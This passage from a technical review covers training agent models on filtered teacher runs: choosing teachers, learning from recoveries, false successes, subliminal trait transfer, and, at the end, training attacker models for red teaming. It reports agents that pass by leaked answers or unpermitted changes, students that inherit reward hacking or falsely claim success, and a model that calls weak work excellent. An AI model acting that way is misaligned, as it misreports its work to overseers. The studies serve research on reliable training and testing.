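Students trained on the strongest agent's runs scored lowest, and those trained on the weakest agent's runs scored highest. But GLM-5 beats Qwen3.5-Plus both as an agent and as a teacher of the 32B student, so worse agents don't always teach better. Each student's score is an average over three trials on 89 tasks. If those 267 attempts are independent, the difference between two of the 32B students has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which leaves the order of the middle teachers unclear. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek as teachers is more credible because it appears at both student sizes and again in a later test on fewer runs.

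Two features of the design put Claude at a disadvantage. Using only tasks that all four teachers solved removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is supplying successful runs on tasks the others fail. Claude also wrote the tasks, so it may have guessed correctly where files were and what they contained, and had less need to look. Its runs are about half as long as DeepSeek's. The result is good evidence that equally successful runs can differ greatly in their value as training data, but it doesn't show that a developer should choose the weaker agent when the tasks are hard.

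### Recoveries or careful checking

Yang and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek's longer runs teach students more because they contain more mistakes and repairs. They used 1,100 hard tasks, with five DeepSeek attempts at each, and trained one set of students on the shortest successful run for each task and another on the longest. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors and the shortest 2.7, but students trained on the longest runs scored lower, at 12.7% versus 13.9% for the 32B student and 5.2% versus 6.0% for the 8B student.

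These differences are within the noise, so there is no good evidence that the extra recoveries helped or did harm. The test is also weaker than it looks, because neither student trained on runs without recoveries. Errors make up about 30% of the turns in both sets.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues trained new students only on runs from 1,700 tasks where no teacher's run contained an error message. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 19.1%, only 1.5 points less than with the full set, which was almost five times as large. Claude's scored 10.5%. Scores also fell by 4.1 points for GLM-5's student and 6.0 for Qwen3.5-Plus's. This is the best evidence that a student can do well on ordinary tasks without seeing the teacher recover from errors. But a run without error messages can still contain mistakes, since ordering the wrong item or editing the wrong line may not trigger one.

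Yang and colleagues think the important difference is how often a teacher looks before it acts. They measure this with the targeted observation ratio:

$$\mathrm{TOR}=\frac{|\{a\in\mathcal{A}:\exists\,o\in\mathcal{O},\;o\prec a,\;\mathrm{align}(o,a)\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains the commands that change something or run a program, and $\mathcal{O}$ contains those that only inspect, such as listing a folder or printing a file. An action counts if an earlier inspection covered the same file or its folder. An agent that edits four files after reading only one of them has a ratio of 25%. Among the four teachers, the ratio is 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek, which matches the order of their 32B students.

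The four teachers differ in many ways besides how much they inspect, so Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of inspection within DeepSeek's runs. For the same hard tasks, they selected one set of successful runs with high inspection ratios, one with low ratios and one at random. The 32B student scored 14.6% with the high-ratio runs, 13.8% with the random ones and 11.8% with the low-ratio ones. This is the expected order, but the difference between the highest and lowest scores is smaller than one standard error. The longest successful runs had a slightly higher ratio (14.8%) than the high-ratio set (14.3%) but produced a weaker student, so the ratio does not always predict which set of runs will train the better student.

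In another experiment they used the masking technique from Step Rejection Fine-Tuning for the opposite purpose, to switch off training on good steps. When they masked DeepSeek's inspection-only turns but left them in context, the 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8% and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. The student evidently had to practise producing the inspection commands, not just see their results. However, the mask removed about 40% of the turns from training, which could lower the score by itself.

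A smaller experiment controlled for this by masking the same number of observation turns in each condition. The 32B student scored 19.7% with untargeted turns masked, 19.1% with randomly selected turns masked, and about 17% with targeted turns masked. The differences again favour targeted inspection, but they are too small to be conclusive.

In the most useful test, Yang and colleagues kept Claude as the teacher but told it to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything, then collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's observation ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude's own score on about 15,000 Terminal-Lego tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. The new instructions may have changed more than how often Claude inspected the environment, but they closed most of the gap to DeepSeek at little cost. A developer with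 a strong, terse teacher could try this before looking for a different one.

Yang and colleagues also trained students on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs. The 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly more than the one trained on 8,100 of Claude's original successes. The 8B student gained only one point from this training, reaching 3.5%, whereas it had gained eight points from training on DeepSeek's successes.

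This comparison changes the teacher, the tasks and the amount of data along with the outcome. The failed runs can't come from the common set, because DeepSeek solved every task in it. Claude's original runs are also a low benchmark. Still, the result adds to the evidence from Slinko and colleagues that a 32-billion-parameter student can learn a lot from failures. It also suggests that a much smaller student may need successes more, perhaps because it is less able to pick up good habits without copying the errors too. One experiment with unmatched data is weak evidence for that explanation.

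The final 32B model trained on 12,800 successful runs and the same 2,500 failed runs, and it scored 24.3%. Its gain over the student trained on 8,100 runs could come from the additional successful runs, so the final score is weak evidence of how much the failed runs helped.

### Other uses for a failed run

One omission can make a long run fail. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that GPT-4o failed 473 of 834 attempts on τ²-bench, a test of agents that call tools. In 67% of those failures, it had made more than half of the required calls correctly. The paper proposes giving the same teacher a cheat sheet based on a stronger model's analysis, keeping the attempts that now succeed, and deleting the cheat sheet from the training examples. The student then trains on successful runs in the original teacher's style for tasks that the filter would have removed.

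Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* that an expert such as GPT-4 succeeds mainly on simpler subtasks, so training on its successes leaves many complex ones unsolved. The expert's failed runs often contain a sound plan or an important action. They identified these useful parts and added them to the training data. Their agent then solved some subtasks that it could not solve before.

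*AgentHER* (2026) keeps the actions from a failed run and rewrites the user's request to match what the agent achieved. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books the earliest one, the new request is for the earliest flight. This relabelling can bring back the averaging problem that Eysenbach and colleagues described. It also turns the failure into another success, so the student gets more data but no example of noticing a mistake.

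Other methods label failed runs as failures when training the student. Negative-Aware Training, a method from 2024, adds a phrase to each prompt that marks the run as successful or unsuccessful. The student trains on both kinds of run, and developers add the success phrase to its prompts when they use it after training. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' reward-conditioned policies.

ETO, another 2024 method, matches a successful run $\tau^+$ with a failed run $\tau^-$ on the same task, according to *AgentHER*. It uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train on such pairs:

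$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^+)}{p_0(\tau^+)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^-)}{p_0(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student raises the probability of the success relative to the failure. The training signal fades once the two are far apart, because its strength is proportional to $\sigma(-x)$, where $x$ is the whole expression inside $\sigma$ above. This factor drops from 0.5 at $x=0$ to about 0.02 at $x=4$. Training is therefore less likely to keep pushing a failed run's probability towards zero, though this doesn't prevent all drift.

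The comparison covers whole runs, so it doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a version that works on individual tool calls. For each correct call, the developers construct three wrong ones: one with a value of the wrong type, one with a parameter that doesn't exist, and one that is correctly formed but makes no sense, such as a flight booking for a past date. The student learns to classify these as errors, but they may differ from the errors it makes when it acts on its own. Even if the student can recognise a bad call, it still has to learn how to recover after making one.

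### Repairs that start from an agent's own mistakes

A developer can teach a student model to repair mistakes by letting it fail and having a better model take over. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method is similar in that an expert labels the situations the learner itself reaches. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to terminal agents. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts a task, and the software saves a snapshot of the machine before running the tests. If the attempt fails, the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from that snapshot. The teacher is told that the attempt failed but doesn't see the test results, so it has to find the fault itself.

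Xie and colleagues keep a recovery only if it passes the tests, uses valid commands, obeys the task's rules and avoids repeating the same failed action. They keep the failed history in context but compute the training loss only on the teacher's continuation. Fine-tuning on 6,000 such recoveries raised the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary successes, so the 5.6-point gain may not be specific to recoveries. The training prompt also tells the student that the previous attempt failed, so the student can learn to repair a known failure without learning to notice one.

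*SteerDistill* (2026) inserts the teacher's corrections at the points where the student went wrong. In one example from testing, the student tries to write to a file that doesn't exist, gets an error, then creates the file and writes to it without the teacher's help. This example illustrates what a student can learn but doesn't measure how often it recovers. The method also needs a successful run as a reference, so it can't correct failures on tasks that have none. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses no teacher, and instead cuts a model's own failed attempts partway through, samples new continuations and keeps those that reach the right answer.

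Hu and colleagues compared recoveries with ordinary successes most directly. They combined tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark for agents that use a desktop computer, into longer workflows in which each part depends on earlier results. Six agents attempted the workflows. For each failure, the researchers located the step that caused it and restored the computer to its state at that step or up to 25 steps later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to finish the task with a hint about the mistake. The hints became more detailed if it kept failing, and after 24 failed attempts a teacher model tried once. The researchers kept the first continuation that passed the check and removed the hint before training.

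They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the resulting 8,577 recoveries. They also trained a control version on successful runs of the same workflows, with the same total number of tokens. The first two results below are for the original model's restored failures, and the last two are for tasks from a clean start. Completion means at least one success in three attempts.

| Training data | Notices the error | Completes after the error | Completes MyPCBench tasks | Completes Odysseys tasks |
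|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The student trained on successes noticed slightly more errors than before, so it is too strong to say that such a student learns nothing about mistakes. But recovery training produced about four times the improvement. It also helped when the agent started the task afresh, so the gain wasn't limited to the takeover situations it had practised. The advantage over the control is more than twice the sampling error on MyPCBench, which has 184 tasks. The evidence is weaker on Odysseys, a set of 200 web tasks outside the training environment.

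Noticing a mistake was much easier to teach than repairing it. Even after recovery training, the student completed fewer than 2% of its own failed tasks. Hu and colleagues found a similar difficulty in six stronger agents, whose individual runs passed 15.6% of the time when the agent had noticed the inherited error and 12.2% when it had not.

Most of the recovery attempts came from the student's own model with hints, so this experiment tests the value of recoveries more than the value of a stronger teacher. Hu and colleagues describe the control runs only as successful executions of the same workflows. If a different model produced them, some of the control's disadvantage could come from a style unfamiliar to the student.

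*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who made the mistakes. The student models operate a computer through its screen. Each training example is one correct step with the earlier steps as context, and the researchers kept the total at 100,000 steps. Some steps contain a reflection, in which the agent recognises an error and responds to it. The main benchmark, OSWorld, has 369 desktop tasks, and a separate test starts the student just after an agent's mistake.

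| Ordinary steps | Reflections | Notices the error | Succeeds after the error | Succeeds on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from people | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90% from people | 10% on people's errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90% from people | 10% on agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90% from agents | 10% on agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Reflections on people's errors barely helped, while the same number of reflections on agents' errors raised every score by much more. People tend to misclick or mistype, whereas agents more often misunderstand the plan or misread their progress. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was a different model from the three agents that made the errors, so the mistakes apparently don't have to be the student's own, though they do seem to need to be similar in kind to the ones it makes.

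Training on too many reflections can hurt the student. Bu and colleagues found that a 10% share of reflections worked best. At 30%, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, below that of a student trained on no reflections. Even their best models sometimes reflected too much and ran out of steps. Replacing ordinary steps with reflections also leaves the student with fewer examples of simply doing the task.

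### Why the recovery experiments disagree

Yang and colleagues saw no benefit from runs with more errors, while Hu and colleagues and Bu and colleagues found large gains from recoveries. One likely reason for the difference is the kind of error. A terminal usually reports a bad command immediately, and a capable model can already respond to the message. Errors like the one Kimi-K3 made with the restaurant order produce no such message. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, 78.1% of errors became evident only three or more steps later, with a median delay of 17 steps. A teacher's successful terminal runs probably contain many repairs of errors that were reported immediately, but few repairs of errors that were harder to notice.

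The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats checking progress and recovering from failure as separate skills. Checking better explains the differences between Yang and colleagues' teachers, since DeepSeek kept its advantage after visible errors were removed and Claude became a better teacher when told to inspect first. It explains the recovery experiments less completely. If only a general habit of checking mattered, reflections on people's errors should have helped Bu and colleagues' students nearly as much as reflections on agents' errors.

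An agent can recover from a hidden error only if it finds the error by checking earlier work. Hu and colleagues' recoveries presumably contain many such checks, and their control runs may contain few, so part of the gain from training on recoveries could come from the extra checking. A control group of equally careful successful runs would show how much, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues included one.

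A developer can teach recovery and still use a success filter. Xie et al. and Hu et al. discarded continuations that failed the final check, as an ordinary filter would, but their runs began after a mistake. A teacher normally starts from a clean state and may never reach the situations in which the student gets stuck.

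## What the kept successes contain

Counting and reading the runs that pass a success filter can reveal problems that don't show up in the student model's final score. The simplest check is to count how many of the kept runs come from hard tasks.

### Hard tasks that disappear

MetaMathQA is a widely used set of mathematics problems with answers written by GPT-3.5. Part of it is new answers to the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems that people graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. GPT-3.5 attempted each problem the same number of times, and the developers kept the correct answers. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 51.1% of the level 5 problems had no kept answer. Level 5 is the largest group in the original set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers, the smallest share of any level.

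This is the expected result of equal sampling, which weights each task by the teacher's pass rate. The teacher may still be able to solve the missing problems with more attempts. Tong and colleagues gave DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a little over 100 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, and it solved 90% of them at least once. With enough attempts, it solved more than 99%.

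They therefore replaced the fixed number of attempts with a target number of successes. Their Uniform rule samples each problem until it has 40 correct answers. Their Prop2Diff rule sets the target in proportion to the teacher's failure rate, with a minimum of one correct answer per problem and a maximum of 192 for the hardest problems. The following table shows both rules applied to two problems.

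| Sampling rule | Teacher solves it 75% of the time | Teacher solves it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts each | 75 kept | 25 kept |
| Uniform | 40 kept, from about 53 attempts | 40 kept, from about 160 attempts |
| Prop2Diff | 48 kept, from about 64 attempts | 144 kept, from about 576 attempts |

The computing needed rises steeply for the hardest problems, so both rules cap the number of attempts. Building two data sets of about 590,000 examples each still took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. This is affordable with a small open teacher, but might not be with a commercial one.

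Tong and colleagues measured the benefit by training students on equal numbers of examples from the same teacher and averaging each student's scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Ordinary sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

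The two weaker students gained 3.1 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones gained about one point or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger students had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Prop2Diff lowered every student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Including one correct answer for each hard problem did little to raise MATH scores. In small data sets, guaranteeing one for each easy problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. Hard problems seem to need many examples each, so a developer who only checks that every task appears in the data may miss most of the shortage of hard examples.

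Later projects choose tasks by pass rate in other ways. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, train agents that search the web. They run each question four times and keep it only if some attempts pass and some fail. If the pass rate is $p$, the chance of keeping the question is

$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4.$$

The rule keeps 87.5% of questions with a pass rate of 50%, but only 34% of those with a pass rate of 90% or 10%. Because it removes easy and hard questions at the same rate, it focuses training on questions of medium difficulty instead of restoring the hard ones. Xie and colleagues did not test the rule separately from the rest of their method.

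Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, instead selected questions that the student fails. They discarded any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest for length and variety of topic. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on these solved 50.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on 1,000 random questions. The difference is four problems, and the two training sets were selected differently in difficulty, length and variety all at once.

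Hard tasks aren't always the better choice. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained students on runs saved during a teacher's reinforcement learning. One training set had 519 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved on every recorded attempt. For nearly every student, it worked at least as well as a set of 10,897 problems with one random correct answer each. But the easy problems had an advantage, because their answers came from later in the teacher's training and Tiwari and colleagues had picked those answers for quality. Ordinary problems may be enough to teach a format and a way of working, as in a warm start, while the gains in *DART-Math* came from training at a much larger scale.

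### Successes that did not do the task

Sampling a hard task until it yields enough successes has a side effect. If sound work passes a task with probability $s$ and unsound work passes with probability $e$, the share of false successes among the kept runs is

$$\frac{e}{s+e}.$$

The more a developer favours hard tasks, the stricter the success check needs to be, because false successes, or right answers reached by unsound reasoning, make up a larger share of the kept answers. Suppose that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer in 1% of attempts. If the teacher properly solves a problem half the time, about 2% of the kept answers are false successes. If it properly solves a problem only 1% of the time, half of the kept answers are false successes, so a developer who collects 40 of them would train the student on about 20 bad ones. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer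 doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they made no further check.

The best-known measurements for agents come from SWE-bench, the collection of software issues from which SWE-bench Verified was selected. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined a GPT-4-based agent's patches that had passed the tests. For 32.67% of them, the issue report or its comments gave the solution. Another 31.08% were suspect because the tests were too weak to show that the patch was correct. Removing the affected issues lowered the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

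*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) found a lower rate on SWE-bench Verified, from which people had removed many poor issues. Of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite. The benchmark runs only part of that suite, so where the full suite exists, running it is an easy way to catch these patches.

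Neither study inspected a training set, and an agent based on a 2024 model may fail differently from a current teacher. But training pipelines for coding agents rely on the same kind of tests, often written by a model. The gap between the two studies also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the tasks, so a developer can't safely use a figure from another data set.

Better tests can't catch every false success, because a leaked answer passes any test. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, therefore had a model review how the agent worked. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made two attempts at each of 1,535 terminal tasks. The reviewer, gpt-5.6-luna, read each complete run without seeing its reward or a success label, so it had to judge the run by the recorded actions and outputs.

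The reviewer rejected runs that relied on leaked answers, changed internal state without permission or got around a required interface. It also rejected runs that ignored feedback or repeated useless actions. But it could keep a failed run if the agent had responded sensibly to evidence, for example by finding the cause of a fault or ruling out an approach. The reviewer gave no credit for extra length that came from waiting or repeated polling.

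Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs, or 93%, and rejected the other 218. The teacher passed 50% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 1,535 runs passed, and at least 1,300 of the kept runs were failures. Even if all 218 rejected runs had passed, the reviewer would have rejected only about 14% of the successes. There could be more false successes than that, because the reviewer may have missed some. Zou and colleagues don't break down the reasons for rejection.

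Fine-tuning on these runs raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is good evidence that a training set with many failed runs can work well, but weak evidence that the review helped, because no student was trained on the same runs with an ordinary success filter or with no filter. The reviewer may also have missed much of what it was meant to detect, as Slinko and colleagues' critic did.

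An agent can also pass without doing the intended work, even if it breaks no rules. In one of the terminal tasks, the agent had to calibrate radio telescope data, which was supposed to involve writing a numerical fitting procedure. The environment happened to include a tool with the procedure built in. The first agent to try the task called the tool, checked the errors and passed. A student trained on that run would have learned to call the tool.

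Zou and colleagues found such gaps by having an agent attempt each task before they collected training runs. In this case, they removed the fitting commands and kept the commands for inspecting the data. A new agent then wrote its own fitting procedure, saw high errors, revised its model and passed. This fix has to come before filtering, because the fault was in the task and the first agent had done nothing wrong.

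### Choosing among correct runs

Two correct runs can train a small model to do different things. A check that extracts a program and runs its tests will pass the program even if paragraphs of unrelated text follow it. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of the unrelated text as much as that of the program.

Tiwari and colleagues found that training on correct programs can make a student worse. Their teacher for coding was Qwen3-4B-Base, and they saved its attempts throughout its reinforcement learning. For each of 3,252 tasks, they randomly picked one saved program that had passed every test, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on these programs. The student's score fell from 17.4% to 8.5% on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and from 14.0% to 4.2% on MBPP+, a similar set. Training on new answers from the finished teacher raised the scores to 22.8% and 17.5%.

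The second data set was about five times as large, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference. A comparison in mathematics controls for size better. With one correct answer per problem, students averaged 47.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, after training on randomly chosen saved answers, and 50.2% after training on a slightly smaller set of the finished teacher's answers. Earlier versions of the teacher had presumably reached some correct answers using methods the finished teacher had abandoned, and checking only for success doesn't filter those answers out.

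A developer with several correct answers to a problem can choose between them. Tiwari and colleagues pick the answer with the highest average log-probability per token under the version of the teacher that wrote it:

$$\bar\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose a clean program has an average of −0.2. If unrelated text of the same length follows it, with an average of −1.0, the combined average is −0.6, so the rule ranks the clean program alone higher. The rule can fail when the extra text is repetitive, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If the extra text averages −0.05, the combined average rises to −0.125 and the rule ranks the worse answer higher.

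Reinforcement learning records these probabilities anyway, so the choice requires no extra computation. Tiwari and colleagues also found that when a teacher assigns high probability to an answer, the untrained student tends to as well. The rule should therefore favour answers closer to how the student already writes. Compared with picking a random correct answer to the same problem, choosing this way raised MATH500 scores by an average of 1.5 points, with improvements in six of nine comparisons.

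GRAPE, a method from 2025, measures each run's probability under the student directly. In the same experiments it added a further 1.05 and 1.23 points on MATH500 with two teachers, but it requires running every student over the whole collection. On coding, the rule that needs less compute scored 0.43 points higher, which is within the margin of error. Neither rule repaired the damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which still scored only 10.8% and 10.1% on HumanEval+. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain.

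Xie and colleagues choose among correct search runs by cost instead. For each question they find the fewest tool calls and the fewest generated tokens among the correct runs. If a run exceeds one of these minimums by a fraction $\delta$, it gets the score

$$r=\frac{2e^{-\delta}}{e^{-\delta}+1},$$

and they keep the run with the highest product of its two scores. Suppose one run uses 10 calls and 6,000 tokens, and another uses 12 calls and 4,000 tokens. The first has the fewest calls but 50% more tokens, so it scores $1\times0.755$. The second has 20% more calls and the fewest tokens, so it scores $0.900\times1$ and is the one to keep.

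Compared with ordinary rejection sampling, this choice slightly improved the student's accuracy on three of four benchmarks without requiring extra tool calls. Accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, rose from 64.1% to 66.5%, while average tool calls fell from 25.9 to 24.5. Accuracy also rose by 2.2 points on BrowseComp and 1.0 on XBench-DeepSearch, but fell by 0.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

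However, Raoof and colleagues got better students from longer runs, and Yang and colleagues found signs that careful inspection makes a run more useful for training. An agent that skips a check and happens to be right produces a shorter run than one that checks first. *SlimSearcher* also favours runs that answer from memory without searching, the kind that *OneSearch-VL* screened out. The shortest correct run is probably a better choice when the teacher and student know roughly the same things.

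### Habits that survive the filter

Reading the data can reveal odd text or wasted steps, but some of a teacher's traits leave no sign a reader could recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call the transfer of such traits *subliminal learning*. In their simplest experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

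Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues is closer to filtered teacher distillation. They fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and had it write out its reasoning on grade-school math problems. They kept only correct answers and used a judge model to remove any reasoning that looked harmful. The student trained on what remained still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students of ordinary teachers did.

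The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, and a short derivation shows why. Let both start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's extra training move it by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

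$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is. A student that imitates the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves, if anything, towards everything the teacher learned. If the two models start from different parameters, their derivatives differ and the overlap could be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many large steps, so the proof makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish its size.

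Their experiments fit this account. Traits did not pass reliably between models of different sizes or families, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which their developer says began from the same parameters.

Later work confirmed the effect but found it fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Removing those tokens from the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it too.

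This is reassuring for most filtered teacher distillation, because the student is smaller than the teacher and usually starts from a different base, as when gpt-5-mini teaches Qwen3-1.7B. The risk is greater when a model learns from a fine-tuned copy of itself, or when a developer uses one version of a model to train the next from the same base. Stricter filtering of the runs may not help in these cases, but a developer can test the teacher for unwanted traits or use a teacher with a different base.

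Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a more direct problem with filtering for good outcomes. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Each of their coding problems came with an incorrect test, which an honest solution would fail and a hack would pass by treating the test's input as a special case.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini generated solutions under instructions that encouraged hacking, and researchers discarded every solution that contained a hack. They then removed the instructions from the remaining examples, so that each contained an ordinary request followed by an honest solution, and trained the same model on them. The trained model nevertheless hacked more often than before on problems of the same kind.

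Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning. Even when the model solved the problem honestly, it had often thought about how to pass the incorrect test, and the student learned to do the same. Subliminal transfer could also have contributed, since the teacher and the student were the same model under different instructions. The first explanation matters more for distillation in general, because it doesn't require the teacher and student to start from the same model. A teacher that always rejects a shortcut could still teach a small student to consider it, and the student might not reject it as reliably.

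The experiment was designed to make hacking unusually likely, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary teacher data has this effect. But it does show that even a perfect filter on outcomes can leave the problem in place. One remedy is to review the reasoning as well as the result, as the terminal-agent reviewer did. Another is to train the student on each run together with the instructions that produced it, so that the student doesn't learn the behaviour as a response to ordinary requests.

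### Students that have never seen an admission of failure

A success filter also removes useful examples of the teacher reporting that it could not finish a task. These runs fail the check, so the developer discards them along with the false claims of success.

Suppose a teacher passes 60% of its runs and honestly reports failure in half of the rest. It then claims success in 80% of its runs, and three quarters of those claims are true. After filtering, every remaining run ends in a true claim of success. A student that copies this pattern will always claim success. If it passes only 30% of the time, 70% of its claims will be false.

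The student can't learn to admit failure from the successful runs, but it may have learned to do so in earlier training. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that habit remains after training on these runs.

The closest measurements come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models decline to answer when a question is unanswerable, lacks necessary information or rests on a false assumption. Training for reasoning reduced this ability by 24% on average. One of the models was the 70-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained this student on samples from which it had removed wrong answers to reasoning problems.

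That result suggests a drawback, but it doesn't show that the filter causes it. Another of the models came from *s1*, whose selection rules did not require the teacher's answer to be correct. Training on long reasoning about problems that all have answers may be enough to teach a student that every problem has one. To separate the two possible causes, a developer would have to train one student on all of a teacher's runs and another on only the successful ones, then count how often each falsely reports that it has finished.

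Training on successful runs did not make Hu and colleagues' computer-use student worse at noticing inherited errors. Noticing an error is related to reporting one but is a different skill, and their control did not include students trained on failed runs with honest reports.

Zou and colleagues' terminal agents provide a more suggestive comparison. One test gave each agent up to 12 hours to combine several partial scans of a scene into a three-dimensional model. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B devised its own quality measure, scored 0.90 out of 1 on it, labeled the result excellent and stopped after 12 minutes. The measure compared the result with only one of the scans, so it missed surfaces visible in the others. The agent scored 48.0 out of 100 on the hidden test. The trained student devised a similar measure but flagged that a high score might only mean it had copied one scan, and it scored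 77.7 on the hidden test.

The student's training data included failed runs and unresolved obstacles, which may have taught it to doubt a good score. But this was one of a few selected cases, the training also changed much else about the student, and the comparison didn't include a student trained only on successes. The case also shows that a model can be overconfident without being fine-tuned on filtered runs.

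Some filters deliberately remove admissions of failure, as Son and colleagues' filter did for research mathematics. Most of those problems were open, so some of the deleted admissions were true. Mathematics scores don't measure whether the student later claimed proofs it did not have.

The most direct remedy is to include tasks on which the right result is to stop. A request might depend on a missing file or contain contradictory instructions, and the success check would pass only runs in which the model reports the problem, so honest admissions would be kept as successes. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested a version of this for reinforcement learning in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Ordinary training had sharply reduced how often models declined unanswerable questions, and making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of that behaviour. The same mixture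 might work for a student that imitates a teacher, but the teacher would first have to recognise the impossible tasks.

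## Models trained to attack

Developers need to repeat red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model break its rules, after every update. People can do this, but their time is expensive and they can write only so many inputs. A fixed set of old attacks is cheap to run, but a model may score well on it only because its training covered those attacks. A small language model trained to attack can cheaply write thousands of new inputs for each version of the target. How well this tests the target depends on the attacker's skill, and therefore on the data used to train it.

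### An early attacker trained on its own successes

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The attacker, also Gopher but with a different prompt, wrote 500,000 questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers kept the 18,444 questions (3.7%) that drew an offensive reply and fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of them, with only one pass over the data to preserve variety.

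They compared this with two alternatives. Few-shot prompting involved no training and put five earlier questions, mostly ones that worked, in the attacker's prompt as examples. Reinforcement learning started with the attacker already fine-tuned on filtered attacks, rewarded it for drawing offensive replies, and penalized it for moving too far from that starting point.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) |
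|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted without examples | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
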